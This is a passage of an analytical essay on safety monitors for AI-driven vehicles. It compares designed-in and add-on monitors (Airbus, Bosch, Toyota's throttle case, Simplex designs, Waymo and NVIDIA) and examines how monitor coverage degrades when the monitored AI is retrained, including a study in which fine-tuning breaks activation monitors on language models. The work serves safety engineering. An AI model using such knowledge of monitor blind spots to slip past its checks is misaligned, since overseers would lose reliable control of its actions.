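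This monitor was designed in but still lacked some of what it needed. Bederna (2005), in *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle*, argues that the monitoring level should have its own inputs, separate from those of the function level, but that this means doubling the sensors. Car models also differ in the sensors they carry, so in practice the monitor gets only a few signals. The function level also keeps growing. When engineers enabled it to learn the end positions of the accelerator pedal, the monitor had to tolerate the largest shift this learning could produce, and wider tolerances let more faults through. Every new function that affected safety needed a new monitoring function.

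Bederna's remedy was to run the function level's own programs on test data and compare the results with known answers. This catches broken hardware but not software mistakes, which Bederna would leave to careful development, with several people checking each other's work. Relying on careful development makes sense for a few thousand lines of throttle code, but it makes much less sense for a neural network, because nobody knows how to remove the errors during development.

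The question-and-answer method has nevertheless moved into self-driving cars. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), one monitoring layer sends questions to the computers that run the driving software and checks for regular signals that they are still running. Those computers use hypervisors, which divide one computer into several virtual ones and let the monitoring layer quickly pause the driving software when it detects a hazard. A further monitor can cut the power to sensors, networks and the controller that runs the first monitor, a degree of control that few monitors added late could have.

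### Command and monitor in one flight computer

Airbus could not rely on shutting off the flight controls, because an airliner needs them until it has landed. According to *The Avionics Handbook*, Airbus's electronic flight control system must not generate erroneous signals, and its complete loss must be extremely improbable.

According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, each Airbus flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. Both channels work out where a control surface, such as the elevator, should be, and the command channel moves it there. The monitoring channel compares the result with its own calculation. If the two differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself from the actuator and another computer takes over.

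The pairing thus turns a wrong output into a missing one, which a spare computer then supplies. Any of the five computers can run the control software, according to Birkbeck's *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*. They all run in parallel, so there is no delay in switching, as Sommerville (2004) notes in *Software Engineering Case Studies*.

Identical computers would share their design faults, so Airbus made them different. Separate companies designed the primary and secondary computers, using processors from different manufacturers. The secondary computers run simpler software that provides only the critical functions. Different teams wrote the software for each channel, using different programming languages.

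This example strongly supports designing monitoring in, because the monitor is as well equipped as the function it checks. The design requires a second channel in every computer and a second programming team. It also depends on written rules. The rules for moving an elevator are written down, so two teams can program them independently and expect nearly the same numbers, although both channels will agree on the wrong answer if the rules are wrong. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a pedestrian, and two networks trained to do it will often disagree even when neither is faulty.

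### Data in place of a specification

The National Academies treat the training data as the specification of a learned component. Designers would first list the situations the machine will face, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. During the requirements phase, they would then state how much data each learned component needs for each situation and how that data must vary.

This plan includes monitoring from the start. Each learned component should have a novelty detector, which needs its own data. Engineers can list what is likely to vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and then collect or generate data that covers those variations. The machine also needs a detector that recognises when it has left its operational domain. To train this detector, designers would gather examples from all around the edges of the domain, so they would need to decide early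 where those edges are.

The National Academies also want each component to quantify its uncertainty accurately. Suppose the van's software predicts a set of places where a pedestrian might go next, with a 99% probability that the set includes the right one. Over 1,000 such predictions, the pedestrian should go somewhere outside the set about 10 times. If that happens 40 times, the software is overconfident, and a monitor triggered by low confidence will often fail to act when it should. Correcting the probabilities takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the van will encounter in service. Someone has to plan to collect this data and keep it out of the ordinary training set.

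Planning everything together also lets designers decide where to spend their money. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off among the cost of data, the errors that remain and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere. If the van's monitor has 90% coverage, the team could halve accidents by either raising coverage to 95% or halving the AI's hazards. If each doubling of the training data cuts errors by a fifth, and hazards fall at the same rate, halving the hazards takes almost nine times as much data. Better monitoring might well be cheaper, but it may no longer be an option if the team has already settled on the sensors and the computer.

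Under the study's recommendations, a separate team should verify the result, using its own data requirements and data. These recommendations are based on engineering reasoning, and experiments are needed to determine whether detectors trained together with a network outperform those fitted afterwards.

### Dividing the work when one part is learned

Aviation engineers have long used monitors to relax the development requirements for complicated functions. They grade the rigour of development from level E, the lightest, to level A, the strictest. If a monitor meets level A, the conventional software it monitors may need to meet only level C. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, asked whether this approach still works when the function is learned, and found problems with both the monitor and the learned function.

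The function itself must still meet level C. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network does, and no broadly accepted way to work out how often a network fails. A designer therefore can't show that the network carries even a modest share of the safety burden.

The requirements on the monitor are even harder to meet. To justify the function's lower level, the monitor is currently expected to detect every failure of the function in all operating conditions. Engineers can derive the possible failures of conventional software from its specification, but a neural network can fail on an input that looks ordinary. Fenn and colleagues note that it is hard to build a monitor for such failures because nobody knew about them beforehand. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they are no easier to assure than the function.

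Engineers discover some of a network's weak spots while developing it, and can program the monitor to switch to a backup in those situations. But a level A monitor then depends on findings from a less rigorous process. If the developers misjudged where the network performs badly, the switching rule will be wrong even if the monitor implements it correctly.

Even the line between function and monitor is hard to draw. Software usually cleans up and rescales camera images before they reach the network. Giving the monitor the same processed images would be convenient, but that software would then have to meet the monitor's strict standard, or the monitor would depend on something less trustworthy than itself. If the monitor uses the raw images instead, its results may arrive earlier or later than the network's.

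A separate sensor for the monitor would avoid some of this. However, Fenn and colleagues report an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) that the main system's perception "will surely be better resourced and more capable" than the monitor's. This is the leftovers argument applied to perception. Jha and colleagues concluded that the monitor should use the main system's inputs, but then a blinded camera would affect both the monitor and the main system.

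One design for preventing collisions between drones divides the work cleanly between neural networks, which give the avoidance advice, and a lookup table, which takes over in the regions where the networks perform badly. The designers can identify those regions because the table and the networks do the same job, and formal verification can establish where they agree. However, as Fenn and colleagues point out, the table could do the whole job alone, so the networks' main benefit is saving memory and power. Perception has no such table to compare the networks with.

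These findings support planning the division of work early, but most of the difficulties would affect a designed-in monitor as much as one added later. Fenn and colleagues also accept that there is compelling evidence for runtime assurance in aviation. They cite automatic ground-collision avoidance, where the monitor does not need to interpret images.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

The best-known dispute over a designed-in monitor concerns Toyota. After many complaints of cars accelerating by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the company's electronic throttle. NASA's engineers studied the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of software, concentrating on the 2005 Camry. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the large throttle openings in the most dangerous incidents. NHTSA attributed the acceleration to floor mats that trapped the pedal,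 pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. NASA added that its failure to find an electronic cause did not prove that there wasn't one.

In 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified to a jury there in 2013 that the car's main processor ran its software as separate tasks. One of them, known in court as Task X, calculated the throttle angle and also contained many of the checks meant to catch throttle faults. Barr alleged that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop this task, which would leave the engine running with the throttle stuck open and also stop the checks that Task X contained.

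Barr also said that the processor's watchdog could not reliably detect when a task had died. A second chip had its own check, but that check responded to changes in the state of the brake pedal. A driver who was already braking when the task died might have had to release the brake before the check would work.

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Toyota has always denied that its electronics caused unintended acceleration. Nobody has shown that Task X stopped in Bookout's car, and a memory fault of this kind would leave no trace once the engine was off. Engineers working for the plaintiffs deliberately stopped tasks in a real Camry, which showed what such a fault could cause but not how often one occurs. The two investigations also differed on whether the processor's memory could correct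 flipped bits. NASA understood from Toyota that it could, while Barr said that the 2005 Camry's could not.

A jury's verdict is weak evidence about what happened inside a processor, so the cause of the crash remains open. Barr's criticism of the architecture doesn't depend on that cause. Running a check in the same task as the function it monitors creates a risk of common-cause failure, because both stop if the task stops, even if that rarely happens.

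The Bosch design also runs the function and its check on one processor. Unlike the Camry as Barr described it, the Bosch design has a watchdog chip whose questions the microcomputer can answer correctly only if the monitoring programs have run. If those programs stop running, the answers are wrong and the chip cuts the power. Sharing a processor is therefore less dangerous when something outside it regularly checks that the monitoring programs are running.

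### Separation that is planned

Supporters of add-on monitors can fairly take the Toyota case as a warning about incentives. When one company plans a function and its monitor together, every shared part saves money, and Bederna and Zeller openly said their design was meant to avoid the need for a second computer. A monitor that another team adds later at least cannot end up in the same task as the function it monitors, as happened with Toyota's Task X.

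Advocates of designed-in monitoring reply that physical separation can itself be part of the design. Airbus planned from the start to give the monitoring channel its own processor and power supply. Planning early makes a second processor, a second sensor or an independent line to the brakes affordable. In their view, sharing components to save money is bad design and doesn't justify leaving the monitor until later.

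Toyota's second chip complicates both the case for designing monitors in and the case for adding them on. Barr testified that the chip already had the signals and capacity to run a better check at no extra cost per car. This check would reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle failed to close. If he was right, the designers had already done the expensive part by giving a separate chip the right connections, and someone could have added the missing check later in software.

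## Designs in which the monitor and the AI exchange information

A monitor with its own processor, sensor and line to the brakes can still make a van nearly unusable. Suppose a lorry is stopped at the kerb, just outside the delivery van's lane. The lidar monitor detects a solid object 20 metres ahead and slightly to the right. It has no lane data and can only brake, so it stops the van. The AI has the lane markings on camera and could have steered slightly left, but the monitor doesn't warn it before braking or receive its lane data.

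Supporters of cooperative designs would keep the separately verified monitor and add two links. One sends the monitor's findings to the planner, which can then correct its path before an emergency stop is needed. The other sends selected AI outputs to the monitor to reduce unnecessary braking.

Sending AI outputs to the monitor is the contentious part of the exchange. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026), certification standards forbid a safety layer from relying on unverifiable machine-learning outputs. The paper tries to work out when designers could relax that rule without losing the monitor's guarantee. It starts from Perception Simplex, the lidar monitor that brakes for obstacles missing from the AI's list.

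### A second chance for the planner

In Perception Simplex, the monitor takes over as soon as a check fails. Synergistic Simplex lets the planner try again first:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as a steering and throttle command.
2. The monitor checks the action against its safety constraints, for example that the van must not enter the space where the lidar has found an obstacle. If the action passes, the van carries it out.
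3. If the action fails, the monitor translates the violated constraints into a form the planner can use and requests a new action.
4. The monitor checks the new action in the same way. If it passes, the van carries it out. If not, the monitor applies its own safe action, which is braking.

The safety proof is short because every path through these steps ends in either braking or an action that has passed the check. The van is just as safe even if the planner ignores the constraints or returns nonsense. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available, and that the monitor is working within its stated limits. Any Simplex design relies on much the same assumptions.

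The proof leaves out the time the planner takes to reply, because it fits both attempts into a single step. If the van's planner needed an extra 0.1 seconds for its second attempt, the delay in the switching condition would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, and at 50 km/h the monitor would have to act at 23 metres instead of 21. With a slow enough planner, the longer distance could cause more interventions than the second attempt avoids.

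The planner also needs an input for the constraints. TransFuser++, the end-to-end driving network that Bansal and colleagues used in their main tests, has none. A team can read a finished network's outputs without changing the network, but can't send it constraints if it wasn't built to accept them. Sending constraints therefore has to be planned when the AI is designed, or at least requires a planner that already accepts them.

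### Which AI outputs the monitor may use

Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Faults can spread along the arrows, each with some probability. The monitor guards the AI's obstacle detector, and whether it may use another AI function depends on where that function sits in the graph:

- Upstream functions feed the obstacle detector. Software that cleans up the sensor data is an example. The monitor may not use them, because one fault could then disable both the obstacle detector and the monitor.
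- Downstream functions, such as the planner, depend on the obstacle detector. The researchers exclude these as well, because using them would create a loop that the model cannot represent.
- Independent functions have no chain of arrows leading to or from the obstacle detector. The monitor may use these, and the paper's example is lane detection.

When lane boundaries are available, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the van's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther to the side.

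If the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the monitor still catches the mistake, so the guarantee of Perception Simplex survives. The cost appears when both fail. Let f1 be the probability that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, for instance by sending the van into oncoming traffic. Let f2 be the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if no monitor steps in, and f3 the probability that the lane fault also misleads the monitor. Then

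f1 ≤ f1 + f2f3(1 − f1) ≤ f1 + f2(1 − f1)

The left-hand side is the probability of an accident with Perception Simplex, the middle is the probability with Synergistic Simplex, and the right-hand side is the probability with no monitor. The middle expression adds the probabilities of two ways an accident can happen. Either the lane fault causes it directly, or the lane fault does not but the van hits the missed obstacle because the monitor has been misled.

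If f1 is 0.2, f2 is 0.9 and f3 is 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.56 and 0.92. Perception Simplex lowers the risk by 0.72 and Synergistic Simplex lowers it by 0.36, half as much. The share of the reduction lost with Synergistic Simplex always equals f3, so a monitor that accepted every wrong lane boundary would give no protection in these cases.

### Sixty runs past an obstacle

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared TransFuser++ alone, TransFuser++ with Perception Simplex, and TransFuser++ with a monitor that used its lane data. Each setup drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in the next lane. To simulate the AI failing to detect the obstacle, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present.

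| | Runs with a collision, obstacle in own lane | Runs with a collision, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a monitor using lane data | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Completing seven routes instead of one is a large improvement, and if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. The completed runs still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone, because releasing the throttle slows the car. The monitor braked when the lane data showed the obstacle slightly inside the car's own lane.

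The absence of collisions is weaker evidence. The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane, even without a monitor. It stopped safely all ten times when the obstacle was in its own lane, but with only ten trials, the collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The conditions were also easy, with clear daylight and no traffic.

The guarantee also assumes working sensors and, like Perception Simplex's, covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues say this suits motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, but a delivery van in a city regularly encounters pedestrians and cyclists crossing its path.

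Since TransFuser++ could not accept constraints, the researchers separately tested the link that gives the planner a second chance, using the nuPlan simulator. The planner completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) in which the AI had missed an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when it began changing lanes before reaching the zone where the monitor would brake. The paper gives no completion rate for the same planner without the link, so it is hard to tell how much the link contributed. Nobody has yet run both links in one driving system, although Bansal and colleagues plan to.

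### Two outputs from one network

The lane link adds more risk the more often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose each fails in one situation in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both occur in one situation in a million, and with the earlier probabilities the lane link adds 0.36 accidents per million situations. If a tenth of obstacle-detection failures coincide with a lane-detection failure, it adds 36 per million. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which is plausible if the failures are unrelated but much less so if they overlap this often.

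Their own experiment gives reason to worry about the second case. Both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network that processes camera and lidar data together. They count as independent under the formal definition because neither feeds the other, but the definition does not rule out a third function that feeds both. In end-to-end networks, different outputs often draw on the same internal features. If low sun spoils those features, the network could miss both a parked car and the lane marking beside it in the same frame.

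The problem is visible in the researchers' graph when the shared part of the network is its own node. That part feeds the obstacle detector, so it is upstream and the monitor may not use it directly. But the monitor uses lane detection, which depends on the shared part. A fault there can therefore reach the monitor through lane detection, even though the ban on upstream functions is meant to prevent one fault from disabling both the monitor and the function it guards. A stricter definition would also forbid shared ancestors, but it would probably exclude TransFuser++ and many other modern driving networks.

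The theorem still holds, because it covers only cases in which lane detection is correct. But a shared fault makes lane detection least trustworthy when the obstacle detector has failed and the van needs its monitor.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a self-driving car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as every braking monitor needs working brakes. They are partly right, since a van that badly misjudges its lane is in danger whatever its monitor does. But engineers can verify brakes in ways that they cannot yet verify a neural network, and a lane error small enough for ordinary driving can still make the monitor respond wrongly. Suppose the network places the right-hand lane boundary 40 centimetres too far to the left. The van may drive normally, but if a parked lorry juts 30 centimetres into its lane, the monitor treats the lorry as being in the next lane and releases the throttle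 when it should brake.

The experiments could not detect shared faults because replaying old commands did not affect lane detection. A better test would disturb the camera images or lidar data and count how often both outputs were wrong at the same time.

A monitor can also use information from the AI without trusting it. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) summarises one such architecture, Certified Control. The main controller must supply evidence that each action is safe, and the monitor blocks the action unless the evidence passes its check. This resembles Sha's sorting example, and it suits lidar data, which its designers used to demonstrate the idea. It is less clear what evidence would prove where a lane runs when the markings have worn away.

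### Changing the monitor and the driving mode together

Aniculaesei and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built the Connected Dependability Cage, a cooperative design for an electric delivery vehicle that follows a postman on his round. It uses lidar to watch a safe zone around the vehicle. The zone grows with speed and bends with the steering angle. A second check measures the sharpness of the camera images to detect problems such as leaves on the lens. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a human can release it.

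The cage also lets the vehicle pass obstacles that are close but harmless. If the vehicle stops where the road narrows, a remote operator can switch it to a limited mode, which lowers its speed and shrinks the safe zone. The smaller zone is reasonable because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance falls from 2.2 metres at 20 km/h to about 0.6 metres at 10 km/h. The monitor therefore allows closer obstacles only when the vehicle can stop in a shorter distance. But the design depends on an attentive operator and a working radio link.

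The researchers ran the full delivery scenario with a model car in a laboratory. On a test track, they drove the full-size vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the safe zone until the vehicle always stopped at least a metre short of the obstacle. After they filtered out stray lidar points, the vehicle also completed several laps without unnecessary stops. Since they tuned and tested the system on the same track, the results show that the design can work at low speed but are little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar streets.

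### A vote among perception models

A later version of the cage, proposed in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), moves the monitoring inside the perception stage. Several different perception models run at once, each producing its own list of objects. A function monitor compares the type, distance and size of the listed objects inside the safe zone. If one model's output differs from the majority by more than a set tolerance, the monitor signals a voting component to exclude it, and the planner receives the combined result from the other models.

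Models that agree can still all be wrong, particularly about something absent from their training data. An anomaly monitor therefore looks for scenes unlike that data. If it finds one, the vehicle is meant to switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning. This system groups lidar points and uses rules about shape to classify them, treating a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. The vehicle could then continue with restrictions or stop in a controlled way. Both monitors also save the sensor data behind each alarm so that engineers can retrain the AI.

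Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they stuck a picture of a car on a box and put the box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model found only scattered points, which it did not classify as any type of vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Two models that disagree cannot form a majority, so the test did not show whether voting picks the right answer. Stopping for a box in the road was also sensible whichever model was right.

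To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the AI on a recording of the scene, the AI recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm in the same situation. This is a weak test of retraining because the AI had just been trained on that scene. The paper also doesn't report how the planner responded to the person once the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

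The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates, and the researchers did not test the switch to the simpler perception system. That switch is the most important part of the design to test next, because the planner would suddenly have to drive using much cruder information.

### Where Waymo and NVIDIA put their checks

Companies that operate or sell driving systems also combine a learned driving model with separate checks, but they publish much less detail than the researchers do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved from many small models to a few large ones. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

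Waymo's vehicles have a validation layer that checks every path the AI proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the layer is independent, tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". The layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is very different from the few hundred lines of provable code that Simplex relies on.

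The validation layer may also not be fully "independent". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a second that interprets complicated scenes from camera images. Both feed a third, the World Decoder, which produces the vehicle's possible paths as well as "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relied only on those signals, a pedestrian missed by the first component could be absent from both the planned path and the check. The layer may have other sources, but neither post lists its inputs. The posts also omit the layer's coverage, its false alarm rate and what the vehicle does after the layer rejects a path.

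NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, runs an end-to-end AI system for ordinary driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Alongside it runs a "classical safety stack", meaning conventional driving software that adds redundancy and limits. This is driver assistance, so a human remains responsible. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler classical stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). This handles situations that are difficult for the AI, but Huang's description does not cover what happens when the AI is confidently wrong.

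For robotaxis, NVIDIA offers rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, and a hypervisor that keeps faults away from the vehicle's controls. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but does not explain what they are independent of. NVIDIA's general safety report describes ongoing research into using learned predictions to judge which anomalies matter.

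In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues are more specific about the performance a monitor might need, giving an illustrative limit of one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. At ten checks a second, the delivery van's monitor, with one false alarm in a million checks, would brake needlessly about every 28 hours. To meet the NVIDIA limit, it could raise at most one false alarm in 360 million checks. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. Topan and colleagues point out that engineers can do this test relatively cheaply by replaying recorded sensor data, because a false alarm counts as a failure regardless of what the vehicle would have done next.

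## Whether a monitor stays effective when the AI it watches is updated

A company that runs delivery vans may retrain the driving AI every few weeks. An add-on monitor seems ideal for this because it can stay the same. Engineers could measure its coverage once, thoroughly, and then estimate only how often the new AI creates hazards after each update. If an update halved the hazards, accidents would halve too.

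This works only if the monitor prevents the same share of hazards with the new AI as it did with the old one, and usually nobody has a reason to expect that.

### Why coverage depends on the AI

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, use a program that calculates sines to explain the problem. A simple checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1, which no sine can be. It always catches a bug that makes the program return 1.2, but never one that makes it return 0.5 when the right answer is 0.9. A coverage figure such as 80% is therefore an average over the program's wrong answers, weighted by how often it gives each one. Another program makes different mistakes, which changes the weights, so its coverage could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%.

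The same weighting applies to the van's hazards. Suppose its AI fails to brake for stopped vehicles 90 times per million kilometres, and the monitor averts 99% of those crashes. Another 10 times, the AI is driving too fast past parked cars when a pedestrian steps out, and the monitor averts half of those crashes. Coverage is 94%, and about 6 accidents remain. An update then cuts the braking failures to 10 but makes the van slightly less cautious near parked cars, which raises the pedestrian hazards to 14. Total hazards fall from 100 to 24, but accidents rise to about 7 because coverage has dropped to 70%. An engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted 1.4 accidents.

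If the update had left the pedestrian hazards at 10, coverage would still have dropped, to about 75%, but accidents would have fallen to about 5. So lower coverage after an update doesn't necessarily mean the system is less safe. Popov and Strigini note that an update is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Developers can sometimes argue this for a small bug fix, but hardly for a retrained neural network, whose response to any input may have changed.

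Coverage carries over in some cases. Engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults then occur more often but in much the same proportions, so the measured coverage should hold in service. Retraining an AI may change those proportions, so coverage measured beforehand may not hold afterwards.

There is some evidence that different traffic scenes are dangerous for different driving AIs. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that searches for scenes in which a particular driving network crashes. Training on fifty such scenes roughly halved the collision rates of two networks. But one of them, DiffusionDrive, got only about a third of that improvement when it trained on scenes generated against the other network.

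### One monitor and five versions of a driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether better driving could make a monitor less effective. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and saved it at five stages. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, compared successive lidar scans to estimate how fast an object was approaching and braked if the car was running out of room to stop.

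Each version of the driver attempted the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The researchers then replayed the runs with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The table gives crashes per kilometre for two of the traffic levels.

| Training stage | Default traffic: without monitor | Coverage | With monitor | Twice the vehicles: without monitor | Coverage | With monitor |
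|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

The figures for default traffic are easy to check by hand. At stage 2 the monitor missed 24% of crashes, and at stage 5 it missed 43%:

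stage 2: 0.50 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.120 crashes per km

stage 5: 0.29 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.125 crashes per km

Although the driver alone had become 42% safer, the car with its monitor had become about 4% less safe. To keep the car as safe as before, the monitor needed a coverage of about 59% at stage 5. Anyone who reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.070 crashes per kilometre, a little over half the true figure.

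With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 driver alone crashed 26% less than the stage 2 driver, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Reusing the old coverage would have given an estimate of 0.107, 39% too low.

The 4% rise could be noise by itself. Each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes, so its margin of error is about four percentage points, and the break-even point was only two points away. The drop in coverage from 76% to 57% is far too large to be sampling error. The crash rate with the monitor also rose at all four traffic levels, by between 4% and 18%. But with the monitor, stage 5 was still safer than stage 1 at every level. Training made the car safer overall, and stage 2 happened to suit this monitor unusually well.

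Terrosi and colleagues think the driver learned to handle the situations in which the monitor used to help, so the hazards that remained were harder for the monitor. This is plausible, but they don't break the crashes down by type. The later driver might also have driven faster, which would have left the monitor less distance in its two seconds.

### How far the result reaches

The simulated driver was very bad, crashing about every three and a half kilometres without the monitor even at stage 5. A commercial system's rare hazards may be quite different. The study also used only one monitor and one series of training stages. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect exists, and say they don't show whether it is common or rare in real cars. They argue that a safety case therefore can't assume the effect is absent. Nobody appears to have published a replication with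 a better-trained driver or a real car.

The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor might cause. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of its checks, which at ten checks a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. These alarms would matter in a real car, and an update could make them more frequent. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that an AI might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger hard braking by the monitor.

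Improving a network's perception could also raise its monitor's false alarm rate. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, one monitor flagged unusual images regardless of how well the network could handle them. If retraining taught such a network to handle dark images, previously useful alarms about darkness would become false.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the closest later experiment, and it used language models. Duan trained simple monitors to recognise, for example, harmful requests or personal information from a model's internal activity. Duan then updated the models without changing the monitors and measured how well the monitors still separated the cases they should flag from the rest. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large loss of accuracy in only 2% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning, which trains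 the model further, caused a large loss in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one monitor in seven unusable.

Unlike the lidar monitor, these monitors failed because fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the information they needed, although that information was usually still in the model. Duan could therefore repair them easily by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculating how to convert the new activity back into the old form. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. There is no equivalent remedy for a lidar monitor that brakes too late for a new kind of hazard.

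A monitor that stays outside the AI may stay more effective when the AI changes. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that predicts failures from camera images and the robot's proposed actions. When the researchers used it, without retraining, on a robot controlled by a different AI, it lost some accuracy but stayed fairly close to its original performance. So the dependence that Popov and Strigini describe can be strong or weak, and engineers have to measure it in each case.

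### Testing the pair again after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the AI and its monitor together whenever the AI changes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise recommends that release tests include the updated AI, its monitor and its fallback running together under the new conditions.

This removes much of the saving that made a separate monitor attractive. Supporting a claim of fewer than 5 accidents per million kilometres requires 600,000 accident-free kilometres. To cover that distance, a hundred test vans averaging 30 km/h would have to drive nearly seven hours a day for a month, and start again after the next update. In practice, most testing would have to happen in simulation. The tests would also have to include hazards that the new AI creates, because a library of the old AI's near-crashes can only show how well the monitor handles the old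 AI's mistakes.

Popov and Strigini warn that engineers can go wrong if they try to save work by measuring coverage separately for each driving condition and then combining the results. Each condition's coverage has to be weighted by its share of the hazards, and an update changes those shares. Suppose the van drives equally far by day and by night. By day the AI creates 10 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor averts 99% of them, while by night it creates 190 and the monitor averts 90%. Weighting coverage by distance gives an average of 94.5%, which implies 5.5 accidents per million kilometres. The true figure is about 9.6, because nearly all the hazards occur at night, when the monitor is weaker.

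Another way to limit retesting is to match the tests to the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis for every change that affects safety, followed by targeted tests if the change is minor and a re-evaluation of the whole system if it alters core behaviour. This is sensible for a new cable or a recalibrated sensor, but when a network is retrained, it is hard to tell whether the change is minor without doing much of the testing first. Automation could eventually help, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence so far on automatic recertification of systems that keep updating.

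### Guarantees that don't depend on the AI

A better reply from supporters of add-on monitors is to build monitors whose guarantee depends on physics. The van's switching condition, for example, holds for any planner, so retraining the planner can't invalidate it. If a monitor averts every hazard of a certain kind, the number of such hazards the AI creates doesn't matter.

Changes to the vehicle can still invalidate the guarantee. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a small vehicle steering around ten obstacles. A shield, a monitor that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, kept the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance. The researchers then changed the vehicle's mass and brakes without updating the shield. The vehicle hit obstacles,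 mainly when it was heavier or its brakes were weaker. With a quarter of the original braking force, it needs four times the distance to stop.

Giving the shield the correct values eliminated the collisions for all five controllers in the test, without retraining. It also made the shield step in more often when the brakes were weak. The simulation had no sensor noise, and the shield was given the position of every obstacle, so the result is evidence about the braking rule but not about perception. For the van, it suggests that updating the monitor for worn brakes and a heavy load matters at least as much as updating it for the latest version of the AI.

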